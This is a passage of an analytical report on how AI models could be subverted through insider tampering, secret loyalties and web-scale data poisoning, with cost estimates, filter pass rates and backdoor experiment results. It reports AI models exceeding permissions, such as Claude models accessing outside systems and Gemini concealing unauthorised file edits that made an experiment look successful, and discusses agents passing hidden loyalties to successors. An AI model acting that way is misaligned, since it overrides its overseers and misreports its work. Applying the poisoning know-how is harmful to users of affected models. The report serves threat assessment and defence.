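The motive would have to be unusual, however. An executive who wants a model to favour the company's products or opinions can order it openly. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company declares. An executive would need secrecy only for an aim that the board, the customers or the government would block, such as gaining power over the government itself.

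Most executives would also need help, since few of them write training code, and any engineer they recruited might reveal the plan. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could replace those engineers. Banerjee expects attackers to use agents in any case, because he doubts that one researcher could train a loyalty into a model unaided.

An executive has no authority over other companies, so an outside check remains possible. Banerjee points out that a loyalty planted at one developer would probably be absent from its rivals' models, so a suspicious government could use those models to check the suspect model's work. This check weakens if one developer gets so far ahead that no rival's model can evaluate its model's work, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

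The closest thing to evidence against an executive is Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views on some political questions. Kwon and colleagues call this tendency systematic and cite it in their case for research on secret loyalties. xAI says it arose only because the model had information about who made it. That is plausible, because a model that has no opinions but has to give one might well look for its maker's. It's also possible that training rewarded answers Musk liked, without anyone planning the result.

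The innocent explanations fit better than a plot does, because a model competently trained to be secretly loyal to someone would not look up that person's opinions where users could see it. But the episode shows that a model can defer to its owner without anyone having deliberately trained it to, and an executive who had planted such a loyalty could claim that it arose the same way.

### AI agents that work on training

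Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI systems among the attackers because an AI agent, unlike a poisoned dataset, can take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Agents that work inside a developer already have some of the access that a saboteur needs. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take the risk from agents they use internally seriously enough to have let outsiders assess it. All four took part in the pilot study behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

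Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up error had left it online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026, and staff found it only in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

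These models were doing what the tests had asked, but in the wrong place. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research project that comes closer to sabotage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised interventions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. In one run it altered files to make an experiment appear to work without applying the change being tested. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to expose failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in everyday use. Exame also reports that a separate set of real incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in October, did not involve the company's internal systems.

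Anthropic thinks the danger is small for now. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. The report separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which is also relevant to human saboteurs.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

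This review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The verdict rests on the models' limited ability, so it will not hold for long if AI keeps improving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a closer look at the company's data, again found the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. AI that matches human experts at such research, which is Davidson's condition for catastrophic attacks, may therefore not be far off.

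An agent would need much more to tamper with its successor's training. It would need a goal that outlasts its current task and a reason to want the next model to share that goal. It would have to predict how a change in the training material would affect a model that doesn't exist yet. Then it would have to hide the change from the people and other agents on the project, perhaps over many sessions. In the published incidents, models mostly misbehaved because they were trying too hard to finish a job. None of those incidents shows a model with a lasting aim of its own, let alone one that it tried to pass on.

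For the next few years, an agent that follows a dishonest employee's orders seems the more realistic danger. It could supply the skill the employee lacks, and the attack would work even if the agent had no hidden goal. But the employee would have to tell the agent what to do, probably in ordinary language. Banerjee therefore suggests that companies monitor what their staff ask of AI systems, which should be easier than judging everything the systems produce.

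### Colleagues, courts and small numbers

Critics of this view can argue that so many people work on a training run that one of them should notice tampering. People often do notice crude damage. Maintenance staff caught Wang's deletion within a day, and ByteDance dismissed Tian within weeks of the alleged tampering.

Whether colleagues would notice a subversion depends on what they check. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors questioned secretly loyal models of three sizes to try to find the loyalty. They did better when they knew whose interests to look for, but still seldom succeeded. Monitoring the training data worked much better and reliably identified the poisoned samples. A developer that keeps and inspects a full record of its training data therefore has a good defence against an employee who poisons it.

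The record is less useful against an employee who swaps the finished model or adds data without recording it. Davidson wants developers to log all training data in a form nobody can alter. He thinks they will probably do so before the attacks become catastrophic, but that this is less likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He also warns that an insider with a password that switches off a model's safety rules might gain control of the company's AI monitors as well. As AI agents take over more of the work, those monitors will increasingly replace the human colleagues the objection relies on.

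The law deters most employees, but unevenly. Wang went to prison for nearly six years, while Tian lost his wages and paid about $75,000. Within two years of Tian's dismissal, investors had put almost $30 million into his start-up. The threat of punishment didn't deter either man, but the employees it did deter don't appear in the news. The threat should work less well on a foreign agent who can leave the country or an executive who can claim to have authorised the change, and a court cannot punish an AI agent.

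The best reason to doubt that insiders are the greatest danger is that so few people could do the worst damage. Banerjee estimates that a list of possible principals, including every technical insider with access to training systems at the frontier developers, would contain 500 to 2,000 people. Many of them are well paid and have a lot to lose. Of the few who might want to subvert a model, fewer still could do it alone and keep it hidden. This fits the cases so far, in which the staff who did harm broke things or copied them.

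But a low average risk per employee shouldn't reassure a developer much, because one person is enough to sabotage training. A foreign intelligence service can look through everyone with access for someone in debt or with family within its reach. It can supply the expertise itself, so it doesn't need a disgruntled engineer who already has the right skills. If AI agents become able to supply that expertise too, a lone employee with a grudge and write access could attempt what now takes a team.

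## The view that small outside groups can already poison a model

A third view is that an attacker can poison a model without infiltrating the company that trains it or working there. Developers copy much of their training text from the web, and the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that almost anyone can create such text. If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, activists, advertisers and propagandists could do it without hacking anything.

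This view is right only if outsiders can get enough text past the developer's filters and the effect of that text survives the rest of training. Researchers have tested these steps separately, on models much smaller than the ones the public uses.

### What it cost to alter a dataset in 2023

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so. Many image collections were only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user had to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so a stranger could buy them and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections, for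 $60 a year.

To find out whether this would affect anyone, they bought some of the addresses, left them empty and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model mislabelled their chosen target picture about 60% of the time.

They also showed that an attacker could time an edit to Wikipedia so that the official copy, which developers use for training, captured it before an editor removed it. They looked for signs that anyone had exploited the lapsed addresses and found none. After they warned the maintainers of ten collections, six adopted checks that reveal altered files. The $60 price therefore no longer applies, but the research showed that a person with little money could get material into well-known datasets.

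For language models, the amount of poison needed still looked like a serious obstacle. Researchers usually described it as a percentage of the training data, and a typical experiment used 0.1%. At that rate, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million tokens of poison, and larger models would require more.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the habit of measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, trained 72 models from scratch. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). At every size, the team trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter,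 a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the largest models, this came to 260 billion tokens. The team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. Each poisoned document had a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred tokens of gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team chose this harmless behaviour because it shows up during pre-training, before anyone has turned the model into an assistant.

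The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

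A larger model is trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. These effects roughly cancelled out over the range that Souly and colleagues tested. If that holds for even larger models, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to insert poisoned documents, and the attack needs no more of them than before.

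The result also held for attacks that did not produce gibberish. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The same was true when the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small dataset). Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

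Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened their German-language backdoor. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that getting a 13-billion-parameter model to produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

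Banerjee and Aarne's other evidence for their claim that larger models are more vulnerable comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025). Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. In most model families, the larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster, but in Google's Gemma-2 family they seemed to pick it up more slowly. The evidence that size mattered was only suggestive in one test, which tried to teach models to write safe code in 2024 and vulnerable code in 2025.

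These experiments are about someone who can fine-tune a finished model on data of their choosing. They are only indirect evidence about an outsider whose text is mixed with the rest of the web during pre-training.

### When the number matters and when the share does

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the claim that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. In that study, 100 poisoned examples made a model leak the private data used to fine-tune it, and they remained about as effective when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

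*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, which gave a model a general leaning towards a subject such as Catholicism. In this case, by contrast, the share of poisoned examples predicted success better than the number did. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%.

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), one model learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but failed with 400. This lower limit appeared to depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. With 500, the effect weakened when added clean data brought the average below one poisoned example per batch. The limit is probably not general, because Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked despite being spread far more thinly through pre-training.

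A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's rare trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response to that trigger. To instill a general opinion, poisoned text has to outweigh the other training text on the subject, which becomes harder as the amount of clean text grows.

Damage to a model's overall quality also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the training text was corrupted. They then measured Δ, the relative increase in the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text:

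Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

*C* and the exponent *a* are fitted to the results, and both change with the model's size and the length of training. If a model's weights responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, *a* would generally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured *a* was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, so training cannot ignore extreme examples without losing useful ones.

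Small outside groups are much better placed to plant a narrow backdoor in a frontier model than to make the model generally worse. For its text to make up even 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token training set, a group would have to supply 100 billion tokens, whereas a simple backdoor might need a few hundred thousand.

### Allowing for the filter

Developers discard much of what they collect, so an attacker has to plant more than the model needs to see. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of the planted text. Their 250 documents, at about 1,150 tokens each, total about 287,000 tokens, so the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million. A model with 5 trillion parameters that reads 20 tokens per parameter would train on 100 trillion tokens, and the planted text would equal 0.00029% of that amount. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need to plant about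 29 million tokens.

The calculation assumes slightly too few tokens per document. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680, which raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. This hardly affects the argument, but other assumptions matter more.

The largest extrapolation is in model size, since a model with 5 trillion parameters is nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. The estimate of 100 trillion tokens also comes from a rule of thumb that a developer may not follow.

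The calculation also assumes that each document has the same small chance of getting through the filter. Real filters look for patterns, so an attack that uses similar documents is more likely to succeed or fail as a whole than to lose a steady 99.9% of them. If the filter recognises the pattern, it may remove every document, and a thousand times as many would not help. Otherwise, most may pass, and the attacker needs few extra copies.

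Banerjee and Aarne also assume that their hypothetical filter never discards good text by mistake, which favours the defender. A real filter strict enough to catch 99.9% of poison would probably discard a lot of useful text too, so a developer that wants a capable model has a reason to be less strict.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used real web pages to estimate the losses for an attacker who uses automated software to post comments under other people's articles. They searched for comment sections in about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran those copies through the published filters used for Olmo 3, an open model. Their results imply the following losses for an attacker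 who tries a million pages.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

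About 0.13% of attempts would succeed. This is close to the 0.1% that Banerjee and Aarne assume, but most attempts here fail before any filtering, on pages without comments. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to make between 100,000 and a million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The same method ruled out automated advertisements as a route, because web-crawling software doesn't record their text as part of the page, so it almost never reaches the training data.

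This is the best available estimate of an outsider's chances, but it may be too high. To avoid harm, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and many websites block spam in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't reveal. Frontier developers also keep their filters private, so it's unclear how much of the poison they would remove. Finally, 250 pages with a poisoned comment contain less poison than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words on otherwise clean pages, while each document held hundreds of tokens of poison.

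Developers increasingly use AI systems to rewrite web text before training on it, which removes some poison by accident. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting destroyed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning, because rewriting is meant to preserve what a text says.

### From the training data to a finished assistant

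Graf and colleagues then tested whether poisoned comments would make a model favour one company over another. They trained five models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included short passages promoting one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When these passages made up 0.1% of all tokens, the highest dose, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model.

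The researchers then used clean data to fine-tune the models into assistants. The largest model's bias fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, but the two largest kept less than 15%. If this trend continued, ordinary post-training would remove nearly all of a bias like this from a frontier model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a much more worrying result with a backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text with poison mixed in. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent had to read. In the other, it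 was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker putting it there.

When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest agent gave the harmful command on 92.7% of tasks that included the company's name. A task counted if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest, so the backdoor was stronger in larger agents. The rare string worked much less well, at 10.5% of tasks for the largest agent. Ordinary ability tests showed no sign of the poisoning.

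However, this experiment used about half a million poisoned documents (0.1% of the text), far more than Souly and colleagues' figure of 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. These were single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but ten times Souly and colleagues' figure was not enough for a reliable backdoor of this more useful kind.

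An attack that rarely succeeds may still be useful to a criminal. An agent that misbehaves once in a thousand tries is a poor tool for attacking a chosen target, but if millions of people used it, some of them would be harmed.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether poison fades or persists as models get larger. One possible reason is that post-training includes many ordinary questions and opinions, which can train away an odd preference, but almost never includes the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn its response to it. The poison also differed: Graf and colleagues drew on only 40 short passages at a time, while Hu and colleagues varied theirs widely. Neither team tested models above 4 billion parameters, so it would be rash to extend either trend to models hundreds of times larger.

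### Campaigns that already plant text

Some groups already publish material that they hope AI systems will absorb, but reports of their success often confuse effects on web search with effects on training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a false page they find can spoil an answer within hours. The page doesn't change the model's weights, so the error disappears when the page does. An attack on training takes months to show, and its effect persists when the user turns web search off.

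**Activists.** Members of Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the campaign offers website owners links to a practically endless supply of faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for web crawlers to collect. A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies. If that is true, some of them may know which faulty data their employers' filters miss.

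There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. Work by Halder and colleagues suggests that this would be hard, because general damage depends on the share of bad text, so the campaign would need an enormous amount of it. Public code already contains many accidental mistakes, and Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random errors. Because the campaign is public, developers can also download the faulty code and train a filter to recognise it.

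*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August. It also reports that such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. The summary draws on search results, so the claim most likely came from false posts on the live web. The incident is therefore not evidence that anyone poisoned a model.

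**Propagandists.** The Pravda network publishes far more text than any of these activists are known to have placed. Wikipedia already links to its pro-Kremlin sites, but Banerjee found no good evidence that their articles reach training data and change models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, supplies some of that evidence. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English-language articles in all of Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

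The articles have therefore reached an archive that developers use, but this doesn't show how many of them reach a model. If they passed filters at about the same rate as the pages that Graf and colleagues put through open filters, a few thousand would remain, but a developer could exclude all of them by blocking the network's addresses. DFRLab predicts that so much propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but a count of archived pages is not enough to support that prediction.

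The archive holds billions of pages, so 40,000 articles could hardly change a model's answers about a much-discussed war. On an obscure subject, though, they might make up most of the training text. The same applies to languages with little text online, where both DFRLab and Graf and colleagues expect models to be more exposed. The preliminary study that Banerjee cites is consistent with this, but its chatbots may have found the network's stories by searching rather than through training. To tell which, a researcher would have to turn search off and put the same questions to versions of a model from before and after the articles appeared.

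Companies have a commercial reason to influence what chatbots recommend, and a marketing industry has developed to help them. An executive at the market research company Kantar told AdNews that Reddit has an above-average influence on AI answers because people there talk to one another. A firm that wants recommendations can therefore pose as a satisfied customer on Reddit.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The article presents this as poisoned training data, but the chatbots must have found the page by searching, because no developer could have collected it, trained a model on it and released the model in a day.

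Live search suits advertisers better than training does. It works at once, and they can see whether it worked and change the text if it didn't. Graf and colleagues' experiment with car brands suggests that they would gain only a little by waiting for the next model. Still, promotional posts stay on the web and end up in archives, so firms may be biasing future models slightly without trying to. Competitors who promote their own products in the same way would cancel out some of the effect.

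**Terrorist organisations.** Banerjee and Aarne suggest that terrorists might try to make models favour their cause, or plant a backdoor in American military drones. They cite no attempt at either. Text promoting the terrorists' cause would have to compete with other text, as the Pravda network's does, and terrorists have less money and less freedom to publish than the network. Websites remove terrorist material, and a filter for violent or hateful text would probably catch some of what remains. Terrorists could disguise it as ordinary commentary, but it would carry less of their message.

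A terrorist group seems unable to carry out the drone attack through the public web. The makers of a military drone probably train its targeting system largely on images that outsiders never see, so the group would need help from an insider or a supplier. A simple backdoor in a public chatbot is more realistic, but it would do little for the group's political aims, except that the group could announce it and claim to have frightened people.

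The strongest real-world case is still Pliny the Liberator's attack on the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, because Banerjee and Aarne attribute it to training on text from public code repositories. If they are right, one person with no inside access has already poisoned a model.

But a chatbot with web search could also have found the repositories while answering, and the user would see much the same result. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model offline and try Pliny's trigger. If it works, the text must have changed the model in training. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as settled but do not mention such a test, so some doubt remains.

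Even on their account, Pliny achieved less than a damaging attack would require. Getting a model to break its safety rules is easier than making it act against its users, and people can get round those rules without poisoning, by wording requests cleverly. Pliny also didn't need to keep the effect secret or harm a particular victim.

### Publishing blind

Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning from outside as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't see or control what survives the filters. Rewriting of the data by AI systems may then weaken whatever is left, as may post-training. An outsider has to prepare poison in advance that will survive all these stages, whereas an insider can adjust it at each one.

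The most alarming experiments leave out part of this problem. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, and Hu and colleagues assumed that theirs would get in. Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text was filtered out before training, but they used published filters that an attacker could study. No experiment has started with text on live websites and ended with a backdoor in a released frontier model.

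An outsider can reduce the uncertainty a little. Some developers publish their data sources and filters, which lets an attacker test poisoned data against them, and Graf and colleagues warn that this makes open models more exposed. Some of the data that passes an open filter will probably also pass a private one. An attacker with money could also train small models to see whether the poison affects them, but small models are an unreliable guide to larger ones, because two careful teams have found opposite trends as model size increases.

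How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Activists who don't care which model they damage can keep publishing and hope that something gets through. A propaganda network loses little if most of its articles have no effect on a model, because it also writes them for human readers and search engines. Someone who wants a particular company's coding assistant to fail in a particular way has a much harder task, because affecting another model, or causing a slightly different behaviour, would be useless to them.

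The attacker also gets very little feedback. Once the model is public, anyone who planted a backdoor can test it by typing in the trigger. If the trigger doesn't work, the attacker won't know whether the crawler missed the poisoned pages, the filter removed them or post-training erased the backdoor, and may have to wait months for the next model to try again.

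## The view that a damaging attack is unlikely for now

A sceptic can accept the results of the experiments with planted documents and the gaps in companies' security, but still doubt that anyone able to poison a model has a good enough reason to do it soon. Criminals and rival companies have easier ways to profit. Someone who wants lasting control over advanced AI may do better to wait until AI systems build their own successors.

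### What a criminal could earn

Banerjee and Aarne give no figures for their claim that ransomware and data theft pay criminals better than corrupting a model, but recent cases show how quickly such crimes can work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whom the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one case they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the victim for a ransom. Such a group can still sell stolen data when a victim refuses to pay, and one of these hackers ran an online shop for stolen card details.

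The waiting times below are rough estimates.

| What the criminal has | Who would pay | Likely wait | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data or locked computers | The victim, or buyers of cards and passwords | Days or weeks | The victim may refuse |
| Stolen weights | The developer, or a state or company able to run the model | Weeks or months | Moving terabytes unnoticed and finding a buyer |
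| A corrupted model | Nobody, until the criminal commits a second crime with it | Months, until release | The planted behaviour may not survive training |

Banerjee and Aarne's own example of a second crime is to bias a model that investment funds consult, after buying the shares it will recommend. A lot would have to go right:

1. The planted text gets past the developer's filters and leaves a lasting preference for the share. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a similar preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment with company brands.
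2. Funds use that particular model, and don't retrain it on their own data first.
3. They follow its advice with enough money to move the price.
4. The attacker buys before the model's release, without knowing the date or whether the poison worked.
5. The attacker sells before other traders push the price back down.
6. Regulators don't notice the trades.

If each step has a 70% chance of success, which is a generous estimate, all six succeed about 12% of the time. If success raised the share price by 5%, a $1 million stake would earn $50,000, so the attacker could expect to make about $6,000, before paying for the attack. A little-known company would make a better target, because there is less other text about it to counteract the poisoned text and it takes fewer purchases to move the price. But large funds tend to avoid such shares, and a burst of trading in one attracts attention. A fraudster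 could also simply publish false praise of the company online for chatbots to find when they search the web, as they found the hot-dog-eating journalist's page within a day.

A poisoned coding assistant looks like a much better way to make money. It could recommend a malicious software package, or write code that sends users' passwords to the attacker. The scheme doesn't depend on moving a market, and it can be profitable even if it fails for nearly every user. Hu and colleagues have already made small AI agents download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Criminals also don't need to pick their victims in advance. Anthropic found that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside.

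This example weakens the claim that a corrupted model would earn little. It weakens the comparison with other crimes less, because a thief can put the same malicious code directly into a software package and may have victims the same day. Someone who poisons a model must choose the package or web address months ahead and keep control of it until the model comes out. Once anyone reports the package or address, the developer can block it for every user.

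No public investigation appears to have traced a theft of this kind to poisoned training data. Such a case would be hard to prove, because an assistant that recommends a malicious package may have found it through a web search, or learned of it during training from an advertisement that criminals wrote to fool people.

### Why rivals prefer to copy

A company that ruined a competitor's training run would share the benefit with every other competitor, but would face the lawsuits and prosecutions alone. If it copied the competitor's model instead, it would keep the benefit for itself.

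Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers without permission. Several of the developers also used Claude for other work.

| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Other reported uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Developing practice tasks for training, research on model design |
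| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answering its own customers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Answering selected customers |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Scoring and filtering training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Judging the quality of answers |
| SenseTime | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors | Not given | Launching and monitoring training runs |
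| MiniMax | No count; sold access to Claude through a shell company | Not given | None |

The counts cover different periods and depend on how much traffic Anthropic manages to trace, so they don't rank the developers reliably. In June, Anthropic told American officials that Alibaba's campaign had involved 28.8 million exchanges since April (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). The much larger total in September could reflect a surge in July or better tracing.

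Moonshot had a particularly strong reason not to damage Claude. According to Anthropic, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Any harm to Claude would have harmed Moonshot's own product. Zhipu also seems to have preferred copying models to damaging them. It tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

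The companies have said little in reply. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours (林, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 2026). Xiaomi did not answer either (unwire.hk, *中國 AI 被指一度由 Claude 代答 解放軍重要地點閉路電視 一度流入美國系統*, 2026). Alibaba had no comment on the June accusation.

Asked about Anthropic's report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not familiar with the details but that China opposed distortions and smears (HK01, *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*). The day before the report came out, China's commerce ministry had called similar American claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. The ministry also warned of countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Its position is slightly awkward because, according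 to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), an earlier ministry statement flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everybody does it.

Several outside researchers were also doubtful, objecting that there was no evidence when American officials accused Moonshot of copying to build its Kimi K3 model, Shen reported in July in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic's later report is far more specific, but it relies on the company's own records, and Anthropic wants Washington to act against the practice. The report gets some support from China, which has reportedly opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the forwarding of users' data, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026).

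Even if every count is right, the copying is only moderate evidence that rivals don't sabotage one another. Anthropic could see the copying because it passed through Anthropic's servers, but poisoned web pages would leave no such record. The copiers were also behind Anthropic. A leading company that feared losing its position would have less to learn from its rivals and more to gain by slowing them down.

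Anthropic seems to have prepared a mild form of data poisoning as a defence. In March 2026 it accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, and confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026). According to the security company Trend Micro, the code included a feature that inserts definitions of fake tools, to stop competitors from training on recorded traffic. A model trained on such recordings might try to use tools that don't exist. The leaked code doesn't show how often Anthropic used the feature, and inserting fake tools is much milder than giving a model a hidden loyalty. But a company has less reason than usual to hold back when rivals are taking its data without permission, because it can spoil that data without breaking into their systems and can call it self-defence.

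### Why a capable attacker might wait

Money matters less to someone who wants to control the most advanced AI systems, but that person has a reason to delay. Davidson argues in his note for Forethought that poisoning attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Until then, people do much of the work on the next model, and a loyalty planted in this year's model may disappear when that model is replaced. When AI does nearly all the research, a secretly loyal model could tamper with its successors' training so that each inherits the loyalty, and the attacker would have to succeed only once. Banerjee makes much the same argument in an essay of May 2026.

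An early attempt could also spoil a later one. If the developer discovers it, the attacker may lose an agent inside the company and the developer will tighten its checks. Let p₁ be the chance that an attack now succeeds and V₁ its value to the attacker, and let p₂ and V₂ be the same for a later attack. If q is the chance that acting now ruins the later opportunity, attacking now makes sense only when

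p₁V₁ > q × p₂V₂

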